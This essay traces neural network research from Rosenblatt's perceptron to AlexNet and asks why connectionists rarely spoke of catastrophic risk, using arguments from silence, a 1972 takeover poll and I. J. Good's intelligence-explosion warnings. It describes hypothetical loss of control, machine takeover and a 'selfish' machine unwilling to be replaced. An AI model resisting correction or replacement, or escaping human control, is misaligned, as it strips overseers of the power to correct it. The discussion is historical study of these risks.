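# Why neural network researchers rarely discussed catastrophic risk before 2012

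## Neural network research from 1958 to 2012 and the danger in question

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths can change. A training procedure shows the network examples and adjusts these strengths little by little until its answers improve, without anyone writing out rules for it to follow. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published an early and much-noticed network of this kind, the perceptron. The leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 belong to the same line of work, but for most of the years between, only a minority of AI researchers pursued it. Those who did wrote a great deal about vision, memory and learning, and little about the chance that such machines might one day escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

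Some of the same researchers now often speak about catastrophic risk. In a September 2026 paper, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both worked on neural networks long before 2012, warned that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", with years of progress happening in months or less. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper names human extinction as the extreme result of losing control. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, counts Hinton among the loudest voices on the dangers of AI since he left Google. 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese account of that month's warnings, reports that the BBC asked Hinton that month whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10 per cent, and he replied that 10 per cent was not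 unreasonable. The public record before 2012 contains few such warnings from either man or their colleagues.

### How a network learns

Warren McCulloch, a neuroscientist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described the basic unit in 1943. Their artificial neuron receives signals that are either on (1) or off (0), multiplies each by a number called the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. It puts out a 1 if the total passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. An input with a large positive weight pushes the unit strongly towards 1, and an input with a negative weight pushes it towards 0. Rosenblatt added a systematic way of finding the weights from examples.

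A unit with two inputs is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the unit should answer 1 whenever at least one input is on. Fix the threshold at 0.5 and start with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If only the first input is on, the total is 0.6, which passes the threshold, and the answer is correctly 1. If only the second is on, the total is 0.2 and the unit answers 0, which is wrong. The perceptron rule then corrects each weight:

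new weight = old weight + learning rate × (right answer − answer given) × input

With a learning rate of 0.4, the first weight stays at 0.6 because its input was off (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0) × 0 = 0.6). The second rises from 0.2 to 0.6 (0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.6). The four possible combinations of inputs now give totals of 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, and the unit's output is correct for all four. A full perceptron also learns its threshold and has thousands of weights instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. Rosenblatt and others proved that if any set of weights gets every example right, the rule will find one after a finite number of mistakes.

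The trouble lies in the "if". Take exclusive-or, the task of answering 1 when one input or the other is on but not both. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The task makes four demands:

- both inputs off, answer 0: 0 ≤ *t*
- only the first on, answer 1: *a* > *t*
- only the second on, answer 1: *b* > *t*
- both on, answer 0: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding the two middle lines gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* must exceed *t*, which contradicts the last line. No amount of training can find suitable weights, because none exist. Geometrically, the four combinations are the corners of a square. A single unit can only divide the square with a straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

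A hidden layer, which is a layer of units between input and output, removes the obstacle. One hidden unit can output 1 when at least one of the two inputs is on, and another can output 1 only when both are. An output unit with a threshold of 0.5 then computes exclusive-or if it gives the first signal a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. Rosenblatt's network did have a middle layer, but only the weights between that layer and the output could change (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024), so what it could learn depended on its fixed first stage. The perceptron rule can correct a unit only if the right output for that unit is known, and the examples don't include right outputs for hidden units.

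Backpropagation avoids this problem by working backwards from the error at the output, using calculus to find how a small change in each weight, in every layer, would alter that error. It then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Deep learning is the training of networks with many hidden layers. The early layers learn to respond to simple structures, such as corners in an image, and later layers combine them.

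### From the perceptron to ImageNet

Rosenblatt first simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. He then built it as a machine with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The Mark I Perceptron had a retina of 400 photocells, 512 middle units and eight output units. Electric motors turned the components that stored its weights. His team showed it to the public in June 1960, two years after the press had promised much more than it could do. Also in 1960, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff developed a related device, ADALINE, whose multilayer successor removed echo from telephone lines.

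In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons cannot compute. One of their results concerns parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs is on. A perceptron can do this only if at least one middle unit connects to every input. Exclusive-or is the smallest case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the book with a hiatus in funding, but opinion had begun to turn against perceptrons earlier. J.C.R. Licklider, who headed the computing office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once been interested in self-organising machines but was openly critical of the perceptron by the mid-1960s. He favoured the rival approach, symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and search.

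The 1970s were an AI winter, the field's term for a period when funding and interest collapse after inflated promises. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Researchers in scattered places continued the work. Shun'ichi Amari published a network model of memory in 1972, and Paul Werbos described a form of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, the ancestor of later image-recognition networks.

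The revival came partly from physics. In 1982 John Hopfield, a theoretical physicist, showed that a network whose units feed back on one another can work as a memory. Given a misspelled word, for example, it can settle into the stored pattern for the correct spelling. Between 1983 and 1985 Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others developed the Boltzmann machine, a version with hidden units and randomness that learns the statistics of a set of patterns. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated that backpropagation could train hidden layers to do things known to be impossible without them. They had reinvented a method that others had used on related problems, but their demonstration was the one that spread. By 1987 a network called NETtalk had learned to pronounce written English and had appeared on American breakfast television.

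Interest in neural networks declined again in the 1990s, even though they were useful. From the middle of the decade, American banks used a network developed by Yann LeCun and his co-workers to read the digits on cheques, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a network for sequences such as speech. But networks with many densely connected layers were difficult to train, and according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, many researchers in the field thought that training them was out of reach. Interest moved to other machine learning methods.

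The deep-learning revival began in 2006, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way of training a deep network one layer at a time before adjusting the whole network with backpropagation. For six years the revival mostly involved specialists. In 2012 a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, now known as AlexNet, beat its competitors by a wide margin in the ImageNet contest, which tested how well programs recognise what is in photographs. Neural networks soon became the usual approach to AI.

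The period ends with that result because it changed the researchers' position as much as the technology. A neural network researcher who spoke about the future in 2010 belonged to a small field whose own future was uncertain. A few years later, the same researcher might be working at Google and taking calls from reporters. Researchers' accounts after 2012 of their earlier views are useful, but they are recollections, given after success had changed both the researchers and their audience.

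### Who counts as a connectionist

A connectionist is a researcher who tries to model or produce intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. The label covers psychologists, physicists and engineers as well as computer scientists, and their goals differed. Rosenblatt hoped to understand the brain, Widrow built devices that engineers could use, and James McClelland tried to explain human thought. McClelland and Rumelhart wrote *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the movement's central book of the 1980s. These four, along with Amari, Fukushima, Hopfield, Sejnowski, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber, are most of the researchers discussed here.

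Some people who studied or used neural networks are borderline cases. McCulloch and Pitts were forerunners, as was the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are repeatedly active together. Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons closely but are counted with symbolic AI. Particle physicists used neural networks throughout the 1990s to pick rare events out of detector data, including in the search for the Higgs boson, but they wanted a good statistical tool and were not trying to build a mind, so their silence about dangerous machines is unsurprising.

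Even now, connectionists do not share one view of the danger. LeCun, whom the press often groups with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, did not help write the September 2026 paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation or of humanity, with extinction as the extreme case. Some writers include smaller harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. It treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

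Loss of control is the form of catastrophic risk in which machines pursue aims that people can no longer correct. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared the definitions in use and found that specialists have no agreed wording. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose lead author is Bengio. Under that definition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Even then, humanity might not go extinct; people might survive but no longer decide anything important.

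All of these definitions are recent and use terms like "general-purpose AI" that a writer in 1960 did not have, so it would be unfair to search old papers for those terms. The test is whether the author had the idea of a machine that acts on some aim and that people cannot stop or redirect.

Several other worries are easily confused with that one. Misuse is the closest, because it can also end in catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use as a source of catastrophe alongside competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that escape control. In misuse, however, people still control the system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that even if engineers learned to make every advanced system do what its operators intend, a small group could still use one to seize power over everyone else. A remark about misuse is therefore relevant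 to catastrophic risk only if the speaker had harm on that scale in mind, and it is not relevant to loss of control.

The same goes for military use. From 1960 to 1964 the photographic division of the Central Intelligence Agency studied whether the Mark I Perceptron could recognise planes and ships in aerial photographs. Somebody might have objected to that work on moral grounds, but the objection would have been about how people use a machine they fully control.

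Job loss is also a different kind of harm. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, lists labour market effects under systemic risks, together with risks to human autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of autonomy as something different from loss of control over AI. In one of its examples, clinicians came to rely on AI support and their ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6 per cent after some months, but they could still turn the AI off.

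Unreliable software is harder to distinguish from loss of control, because the safety report classifies both as malfunctions. A network that misreads a cheque has failed at its task, but the bank can overrule it, retrain it or go back to using clerks. Many simultaneous errors in a power grid or a missile warning system could do enormous damage and so count as a catastrophic risk. They become a loss of control only if the machine keeps pursuing an aim and the people in charge can no longer correct it.

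## What the claim of silence says and how to test it

Testing the claim that neural network researchers rarely discussed catastrophic risk before 2012 requires defining the researchers, the risk, the period and the documents that count. Here the researchers are connectionists, and the period runs from Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 to the ImageNet result of 2012. Catastrophic risk means harm from AI on the scale of a civilisation, including loss of control. The documents are those that researchers addressed to colleagues or the public at the time, such as papers, books, lectures and interviews. A private letter from 1985 would be good evidence of what its author believed, but it would not count as public discussion. An interview given in 2023 about what someone thought in 1985 is weaker evidence of that belief, and it does not count as public discussion in 1985 either.

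Denials also count as discussion. If a connectionist had written in 1985 that fears of runaway machines were nonsense, she would have been discussing the risk. The claim is therefore that both warnings and dismissals are scarce. It concerns what people published, and inferring what they believed takes a further argument.

"Rarely" is the vaguest word in the claim, and one clear warning would not refute it the way it would refute "never." Connectionists were also few for most of the period, so they would have produced only a handful of statements about danger even if they had discussed it as often as everyone else in AI. It is therefore more useful to compare what they said with what other AI researchers said in the same years.

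### Five states behind a silent record

Suppose that a researcher who trained networks in the 1980s published nothing about the danger. At least five different things could have been true.

- Unconceived danger: the idea never arose. An engineer trains networks to remove echo from telephone lines and reads journals about signal processing. If a friend asked him over dinner whether such a machine might one day resist being turned off, he would be hearing the question for the first time.
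- Disbelieved danger: the researcher thought about it and rejected it. A psychologist has read plenty of science fiction about rebellious computers. She thinks that her network, which learns the past tenses of English verbs, has no more will of its own than a thermostat, and that its successors won't either. It doesn't occur to her that this is worth writing down.
- Deferred danger: the researcher accepted it but left it for later. A physicist agrees that a machine cleverer than people could be dangerous. He expects one in about a century and assumes that people who know what it looks like will deal with it.
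- Withheld danger: the researcher believed in it and said nothing. A computer scientist is worried, but her grant is up for renewal in the spring and she thinks the reviewers would take her for a crank. The worry goes into her diary.
- Unheard danger: the researcher did speak, and nobody noticed or kept the words. A lecturer spends the last ten minutes of a course in 1984 warning his students about machines with goals. Nobody tapes the lecture, and he throws out his notes when he retires.

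None of the five published anything about catastrophic risk, though three were worried about it and the engineer and the psychologist were not. Other evidence could tell them apart. The diary would reveal the withheld worry, and a former student's notebook might record what was said in the lecture. Only a direct question would identify the engineer and the psychologist, because the engineer would be surprised by it and the psychologist would have an answer ready.

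A whole field is likely to contain all five at once, and one person can pass through several in a career. The idea was certainly available, since the British statistician I. J. Good speculated about perceptrons and the future of intelligent machines in a 1959 lecture. It is hard to believe that nobody in the field had come across the idea, but the lecture doesn't show that any particular engineer had.

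The usual explanations of the silence also differ in what they imply about whether researchers were worried and whether they said so. Wariness of hype and self-interest are both reasons to keep a worry private. A researcher on the margins of the field might also have kept quiet, or might have spoken up and gone unheard. Someone who thought human-level AI was far off would have had a reason to defer the problem, or to dismiss it if they thought such AI would never arrive.

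### When silence is evidence

To argue from silence is to infer that a belief or event was absent because the record doesn't mention it. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, takes his first example from a Sherlock Holmes story. A racehorse disappears from its stable at night, nobody mentions hearing the stable's dog bark, and Holmes infers that the thief was someone the dog knew. The inference works only if the dog would have barked at a stranger and somebody would have heard it. Duncan points out that Holmes checks neither condition. The dog could have been asleep or drugged, and the witnesses might not have been paying attention.

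In a 1966 article, John Lange gathered three conditions for a sound argument from silence from older handbooks of historical method. As Duncan reports them, there must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. For example, if a town chronicler noted every fire and the surviving chronicle lists none for 1340, there was probably no fire that year.

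A paper about recognizing handwritten digits falls far short of the second condition, because nobody writes such a paper to list their worries about the future. A chapter on the social consequences of neural networks or a reply to a questionnaire about the dangers of AI would come much closer to meeting it. According to Duncan, Lange concluded that historians have to judge each case separately and that silence can suggest a conclusion but never prove one.

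Lange wanted someone to put the argument in terms of probability, and the philosopher Timothy McGrew did so in 2014. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out McGrew's method as three questions. If the event happened, how likely was the author to notice it? If he noticed it, how likely was he to write it down? If he wrote it down, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate of how likely historians would be to know of a mention if the event had happened.

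The product shrinks quickly. Suppose the historian starts at even odds on whether the event happened, and assumes that no author would mention an event that never took place. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, their product is about 0.73, and silence raises the probability that nothing happened from 0.5 to 0.79, which makes a respectable argument. If each is 0.67, which still sounds fairly high, the product is 0.30 and the probability stays below 0.6.

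McGrew's first question isn't needed when asking whether a researcher believed in the danger, since people generally know what they believe, but the other two still apply. Suppose a believer had a 0.5 chance of mentioning the danger in public, and any such statement had a 0.8 chance of surviving where a historian would find it. The chance that a mention can be read today is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the chance of finding no mention from that believer is 0.6. The chance of survival would be lower for lectures and department newsletters, and lower still for anything Amari or Fukushima wrote only in Japanese, if the historian reads only English.

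An argument from silence is even weaker when the silence is second-hand. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own writings are largely lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who never reports that Papias mentioned those gospels. The argument therefore needs six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. Six values of 0.95 make it about as strong as a first-hand argument with three values of 0.9, but with six values of 0.6 the silence barely changes the odds. Concluding that connectionists gave no warnings because the standard histories of AI quote none has the same weakness, since the historians may have had no interest in the subject.

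The amount of searching matters too. Duncan discusses the philosopher Douglas Walton's example of an FBI investigation that searches at length, finds no sign that a man is a communist, and concludes that he probably isn't one. That conclusion is reasonable, but without the investigation the lack of evidence would mean very little. Searching a few famous papers is likewise a much weaker test of the claim about connectionists than reading their interviews, popular articles and conference discussions.

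### The cost of speaking

Bayes's rule shows how much a silence should change a belief. It combines how likely someone thought a claim before seeing the evidence with how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

P(belief | silence) = P(belief) × P(silence | belief) ÷ P(silence)

The vertical bar means "given". The numbers in this example are invented. In a group of 1,000 connectionists, 300 believe in the danger and 700 do not, so the prior probability of belief is 0.30. An unbeliever stays silent with probability 0.98, which gives 686 silent unbelievers. The other 14 mention the danger, perhaps to dismiss it. The number of silent believers depends on how willing believers are to speak.

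| Chance that a believer stays silent | Silent believers | Everyone who is silent | Share of the silent who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 294 | 980 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 866 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 716 | 0.04 |

If little discourages researchers from speaking, nearly all who believe in the danger will mention it, and a researcher who says nothing almost certainly doesn't believe in it. If a believer has a 0.6 chance of staying silent, silence lowers the probability of belief only from 0.30 to about 0.21. If believers are as quiet as unbelievers, silence is no evidence at all. What silence shows therefore depends on how much discourages believers from mentioning the danger. Ridicule and the loss of a grant are obvious deterrents, but a conference page limit is one too, even though nobody would be ashamed of giving in to it.

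A researcher's long silence about the danger is strong evidence against belief only if the researcher had several different kinds of opportunity to speak, and at least some were easy to take. Suppose a researcher publishes ten papers and mentions the danger in none of them. If each paper were an independent decision, with the 0.6 and 0.98 used above, the probability of belief would fall to about 0.003. But the decisions are seldom independent. A believer who keeps quiet in 1986 because journals don't print such remarks will probably keep quiet in 1987 for the same reason. If one lasting reason explains all ten silences, they are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.21.

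Sources can also have a motive to speak. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a study of when people are right to infer something from silence, is mainly about sources who would like to say something but are held back by a constraint such as the need to be accurate. It suggests that such a person's silence implies disbelief in what he would have liked to say. A connectionist applying for money in 1988 would presumably have liked to tell the agency that his work was harmless. If an official asked about the danger and he changed the subject, that would be a reason to think he had doubts. But his silence means little if no official asked, because he then had nothing to evade.

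The rule's inputs have to come from outside it, as Duncan observes about Bayesian treatments of silence in general. Nobody knows whether the right figure for a connectionist in 1988 was 0.6 or 0.95. But we can look for situations where speaking was clearly hard or clearly easy.

### What research papers leave out

The closest thing to a systematic count comes from the end of the period. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and graded its treatment of possible negative effects on a four-step scale: no mention, a mention without discussion, a discussion, and a discussion that deepened the reader's understanding.

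Pairs of annotators graded 40 of the papers twice. Their agreement on negative effects was substantial, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 100 papers, 98 didn't mention negative effects, one mentioned them, one discussed them, and none reached the top step.

The team lists every paper's score in an appendix, and all 47 papers from the earlier group (two from 2010) scored zero. Twelve are plainly about neural networks, and their authors include Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Andrew Ng, then a leading machine learning researcher at Stanford. The other 35 deal with different methods or problems, such as ranking search results or predicting links in a network of people. The grading covered every kind of harm, so a paper would have scored above zero if its author had suggested that the research might end in catastrophe. One paper with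 a zero is about keeping training data private, which suggests that the annotators counted harms from the authors' own work but not hazards the authors set out to reduce.

On this evidence connectionists were silent, but so was everybody around them. Birhane and colleagues suggest a reason when they explain why they chose conference papers. Space is limited, so authors must choose what to emphasise, and they write to persuade reviewers from their own community. They mostly justify their work by its performance and novelty, and 68 of the 100 papers do not mention any need in society the work might meet. Because most authors leave out the benefits to society, conference papers are a poor place to look for their fears.

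The later papers are stronger evidence of this. The dangers of AI were a public topic by 2018 and 2019, yet 51 of the 53 papers from those years scored zero. The two exceptions were a set of language tests and a study of machine-written fake news, and neither was about loss of control. A 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika scored zero, and four years later Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the interviewer Alexander Kruel in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. A 2018 paper he co-wrote also scored zero, though his view may have changed by then.

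Conference papers therefore belong near the top row of the table, where researchers who believed in the danger and those who didn't are almost equally silent. The papers support the claim that connectionists rarely wrote about danger, at least in their most visible technical work, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those researchers believed in it.

The sample has limits even for the narrower purpose. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers rather than a random sample, and they leave to later work whether comparisons between their chosen years hold more widely. Their sample also includes nothing from before 2008. A similar count of *Parallel Distributed Processing* and the early NeurIPS volumes would be more useful for this question, because authors in the 1980s had a new movement to explain and more room to speculate.

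### What the rest of AI said

The other test is to compare connectionists with other AI researchers. If both groups were equally silent, the main explanation must be something they shared, such as the habits of technical writing or a belief that human-level AI was far away, rather than something that affected only connectionists. For example, if embarrassment over the publicity for Rosenblatt's perceptron made connectionists afraid to talk about powerful machines, researchers in symbolic AI, who did not share that embarrassment, should have talked more freely.

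In technical papers, the Birhane data show no difference between neural network research and the rest of machine learning. Outside technical papers, some AI researchers did discuss catastrophic risk, especially when asked.

The best early evidence is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who ran research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh and was one of Britain's best-known AI researchers, published the results in *Nature* in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others chose "substantial", and only a few chose "overwhelming", according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects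 forecasts about AI.

People answering a questionnaire can acknowledge a risk without having to raise the subject, defend an argument or find a journal that will print it. Close to half of those who answered acknowledged a serious risk, a far larger share than anyone would guess from the technical literature of the time. For AI as a whole, then, the lack of published warnings in the early 1970s was not good evidence that researchers saw no serious risk.

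The poll can't show much more than that. Michie's article gives few details of the method, and AI Impacts (2015) could not establish whether he ran the poll himself. Without a list of respondents, nobody can tell how many worked on neural networks, and in 1972, three years after *Perceptrons*, the number was probably small. Not everyone answered the takeover question. Someone who thought the risk small but worth worrying about had no obvious choice among the three answers. "Takeover" could also mean anything from a hostile seizure of power to a gradual handover that people might welcome, although the word "risk" suggests something unwelcome. Most respondents expected machine intelligence to enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

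Their views did not come from a belief that the machines were about to arrive. According to AI Impacts, the respondents split into three groups of roughly similar size, expecting machines to match people in about 20 years, in about 50, or later still. Grace (2015) remarks in *Michie and overoptimism* that they don't seem especially optimistic for scientists of their time. She knew of no other survey on the subject for the next three decades. That gap covers the whole connectionist revival of the 1980s, so no known poll gave Rumelhart or Hinton the same easy opportunity to state their views in 1986.

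In June 1972 Michie also took part in a meeting at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, where ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries discussed threats to humanity from machines as intelligent as people. The group included Cordell Green of Stanford, who worked on automated reasoning, and Peter Landin of Queen Mary College, a theorist of programming languages. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting and of attitudes in the 1970s, describes how the group considered the threats but put off any action until the technology was more advanced. The participants said that 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of their research on society.

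If we take the participants at their word, they had set the danger aside for later. The history argues that they were disingenuous and delayed because of their own political views of the future and threats to their funding, which would mean they withheld part of their concern. Even for a meeting on exactly this subject, with a historian going through the evidence, it is hard to tell deferred concern from withheld concern. The participants could also have had both reasons, since a person who worries about losing a grant will easily agree that a problem can wait.

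Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to hand some decisions over to computers, even if computers can make them. *Good Data Going Bad*, a 1984 computer magazine column, summarises his case after a television debate between him and Michie. He thought that computer systems were already growing beyond human comprehension and would do so faster in future, and he was deeply concerned that human values played no part in what intelligent machines decided.

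This is close to loss of control but not quite the same. People who cannot understand a system will have trouble correcting it, and many later warnings centre on a machine that takes no account of human values. But Weizenbaum mainly criticised the people who gave such systems authority, and his argument did not require the machines to have aims of their own. His book still counts as a prominent warning about AI from someone inside the field, but it was not a connectionist's warning, since ELIZA worked by hand-written rules.

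The columnist thought that Weizenbaum looked defeated throughout the debate and that Michie looked "immensely smug". One viewer's impression is thin evidence, but it gives some idea of what a critic could expect. Michie's opposition to Weizenbaum also makes it harder to divide researchers neatly into worried and unworried, because Michie had reported the takeover poll and gone to Serbelloni.

In 2008, near the end of the period, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on long-term AI futures as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and the members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In an interim report that August, the chairs described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent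 systems. But they also reported a shared view that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes.

Most of the panel had therefore considered the danger and doubted it, so their state was closest to disbelieved danger. The members came from many parts of AI and included Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Ng was probably the member closest to a connectionist. His group had produced three of the twelve neural network papers in the Birhane sample, though he was also known for robotics and other kinds of machine learning. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber were not on the panel and did not attend its meeting, so the meeting is not evidence that they kept quiet.

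The absence of connectionist warnings may only reflect how few connectionists there were. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI researchers made 20 notable statements about catastrophic risk in some decade, and that connectionists made up 5 per cent of the field. If connectionists were as likely to speak as anyone else, we would expect one statement from them, and the chance of finding none would be 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 per cent. If they made up 20 per cent of the field, we would expect four statements, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 per cent, so their silence would need explaining. The connectionist share of AI was much smaller in 1975 than in 1988, so for the same total number of statements, finding none from connectionists is weaker evidence of unusual silence in the 1970s than in the 1980s.

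## Warnings about learning machines already in print by 1965

Warnings about intelligent machines were in print before 1965, so the silence among neural network researchers cannot be explained by nobody having thought of the danger. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a warning from 1951 in which Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moments, Turing thought that the human species would feel greatly humbled. I. J. Good and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener later gave longer warnings. Both wrote about machines that learn, and Good gave his warning at the end of a lecture on the perceptron.

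### Good's lecture on the perceptron

In December 1958 Good, who then worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, gave a lecture sponsored by a department of IBM's research laboratory in New York State. IBM printed a version the next June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). It contrasted Rosenblatt's plan of imitating the brain with the more common one of analysing intelligent activities and programming a machine to perform them.

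Good doubted that Rosenblatt had achieved much so far. Rosenblatt had spoken the previous month at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and two people told Good that Rosenblatt had said there that his new mathematics superseded his old mathematics and was also incorrect. Since Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, Good saw no point in quoting any of them precisely. The experiments were hard to make out from the publications. A perceptron could apparently tell shapes in the left half of its field of view from shapes in the right half, and was rumoured to tell squares from circles. Good's modest explanation of how it might do so was that after it has seen many squares, any new square will cover much the same area as one of the earlier ones.

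He listed Rosenblatt's main contributions, starting with the choice of a good name and the resulting publicity, which had helped to bring in a grant of $100,000. He also credited Rosenblatt with thinking a lot about artificial neurons and with attempting theorems that mathematicians ought to take up. He supported this work, but he was equally in favour of programs for logic, geometry and chess.

Good's forecast therefore didn't come from excitement about Rosenblatt's results. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build a really useful artificial brain within the next century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant roughly 1972 to 1988. He saw the huge number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion on the estimate he used, as an obstacle. But he expected electronic units to run perhaps a million times as fast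 as neurons within ten years, and he thought engineers could improve their designs intelligently, whereas evolution was blind and wasteful. He thought the machine would probably combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks, and compared this division to the one between the conscious and unconscious mind.

Good considered what would happen once a machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He saw two possible outcomes, a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought the result would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

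This is clearly a warning of catastrophic risk, and it includes much of what later writers mean by loss of control: machines are more capable than people, the machines decide the outcome, and the remedy is to give them the right aim. But it takes up only a few sentences, and Good didn't explain how anyone would give a machine an aim or why a machine with the wrong one would exterminate people. Elsewhere in the lecture he came closer to describing a mechanism. By his definition, an organisation with an aim learns when it changes its procedure for achieving that aim in response to experience, in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method of making these changes can also improve with experience, which he called "learning of type II". He also suggested that a machine could reward itself for finding a better way to classify what it had experienced. Such a machine could improve how it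 learns without a person supervising each step.

### The case for a slow transition

Good ended with an argument about timing, which can be set out in four steps:

1. No artificial brain will be really useful until it is near a critical size.
2. Once one reaches that size, people will soon have a great many exceedingly good machines, so the transition will be very short.
3. People need time to adapt to such machines.
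4. Simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers lengthens the transition.

He concluded that safety made it especially important to work on general-purpose computers, the approach that competed with Rosenblatt's.

The prediction of a sudden change depends on the claim about critical size. If small artificial brains are useful, people will get used to them gradually, and the change need not be sudden. The cheque-reading networks of the 1990s were useful, though far smaller than a brain. The claim that general-purpose computing lengthens the transition is also open to question. Good thought that programs on such computers had already had limited success, so people would meet partly intelligent machines earlier. But he also expected the finished machine to contain a general-purpose computer, so better programs would supply half of the combination and might bring the explosion forward.

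### The ultraintelligent machine

Good (1962) returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a book of scientific speculations. He guessed that the great change would come in 1978. He reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If people could do that, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and one that matched the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

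Good also answered a possible objection that a machine can't have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain. A "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, but its owners could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Good's 1962 essay describes milder dangers than the lecture and does not mention extermination. He mentioned unemployment, overpopulation after the end of disease, and conflict between rival machines. To avoid such conflict, he proposed a single "oracle" controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he wrote, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together: "Oracles of the world unite!" A reader could easily have taken all this as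 a joke.

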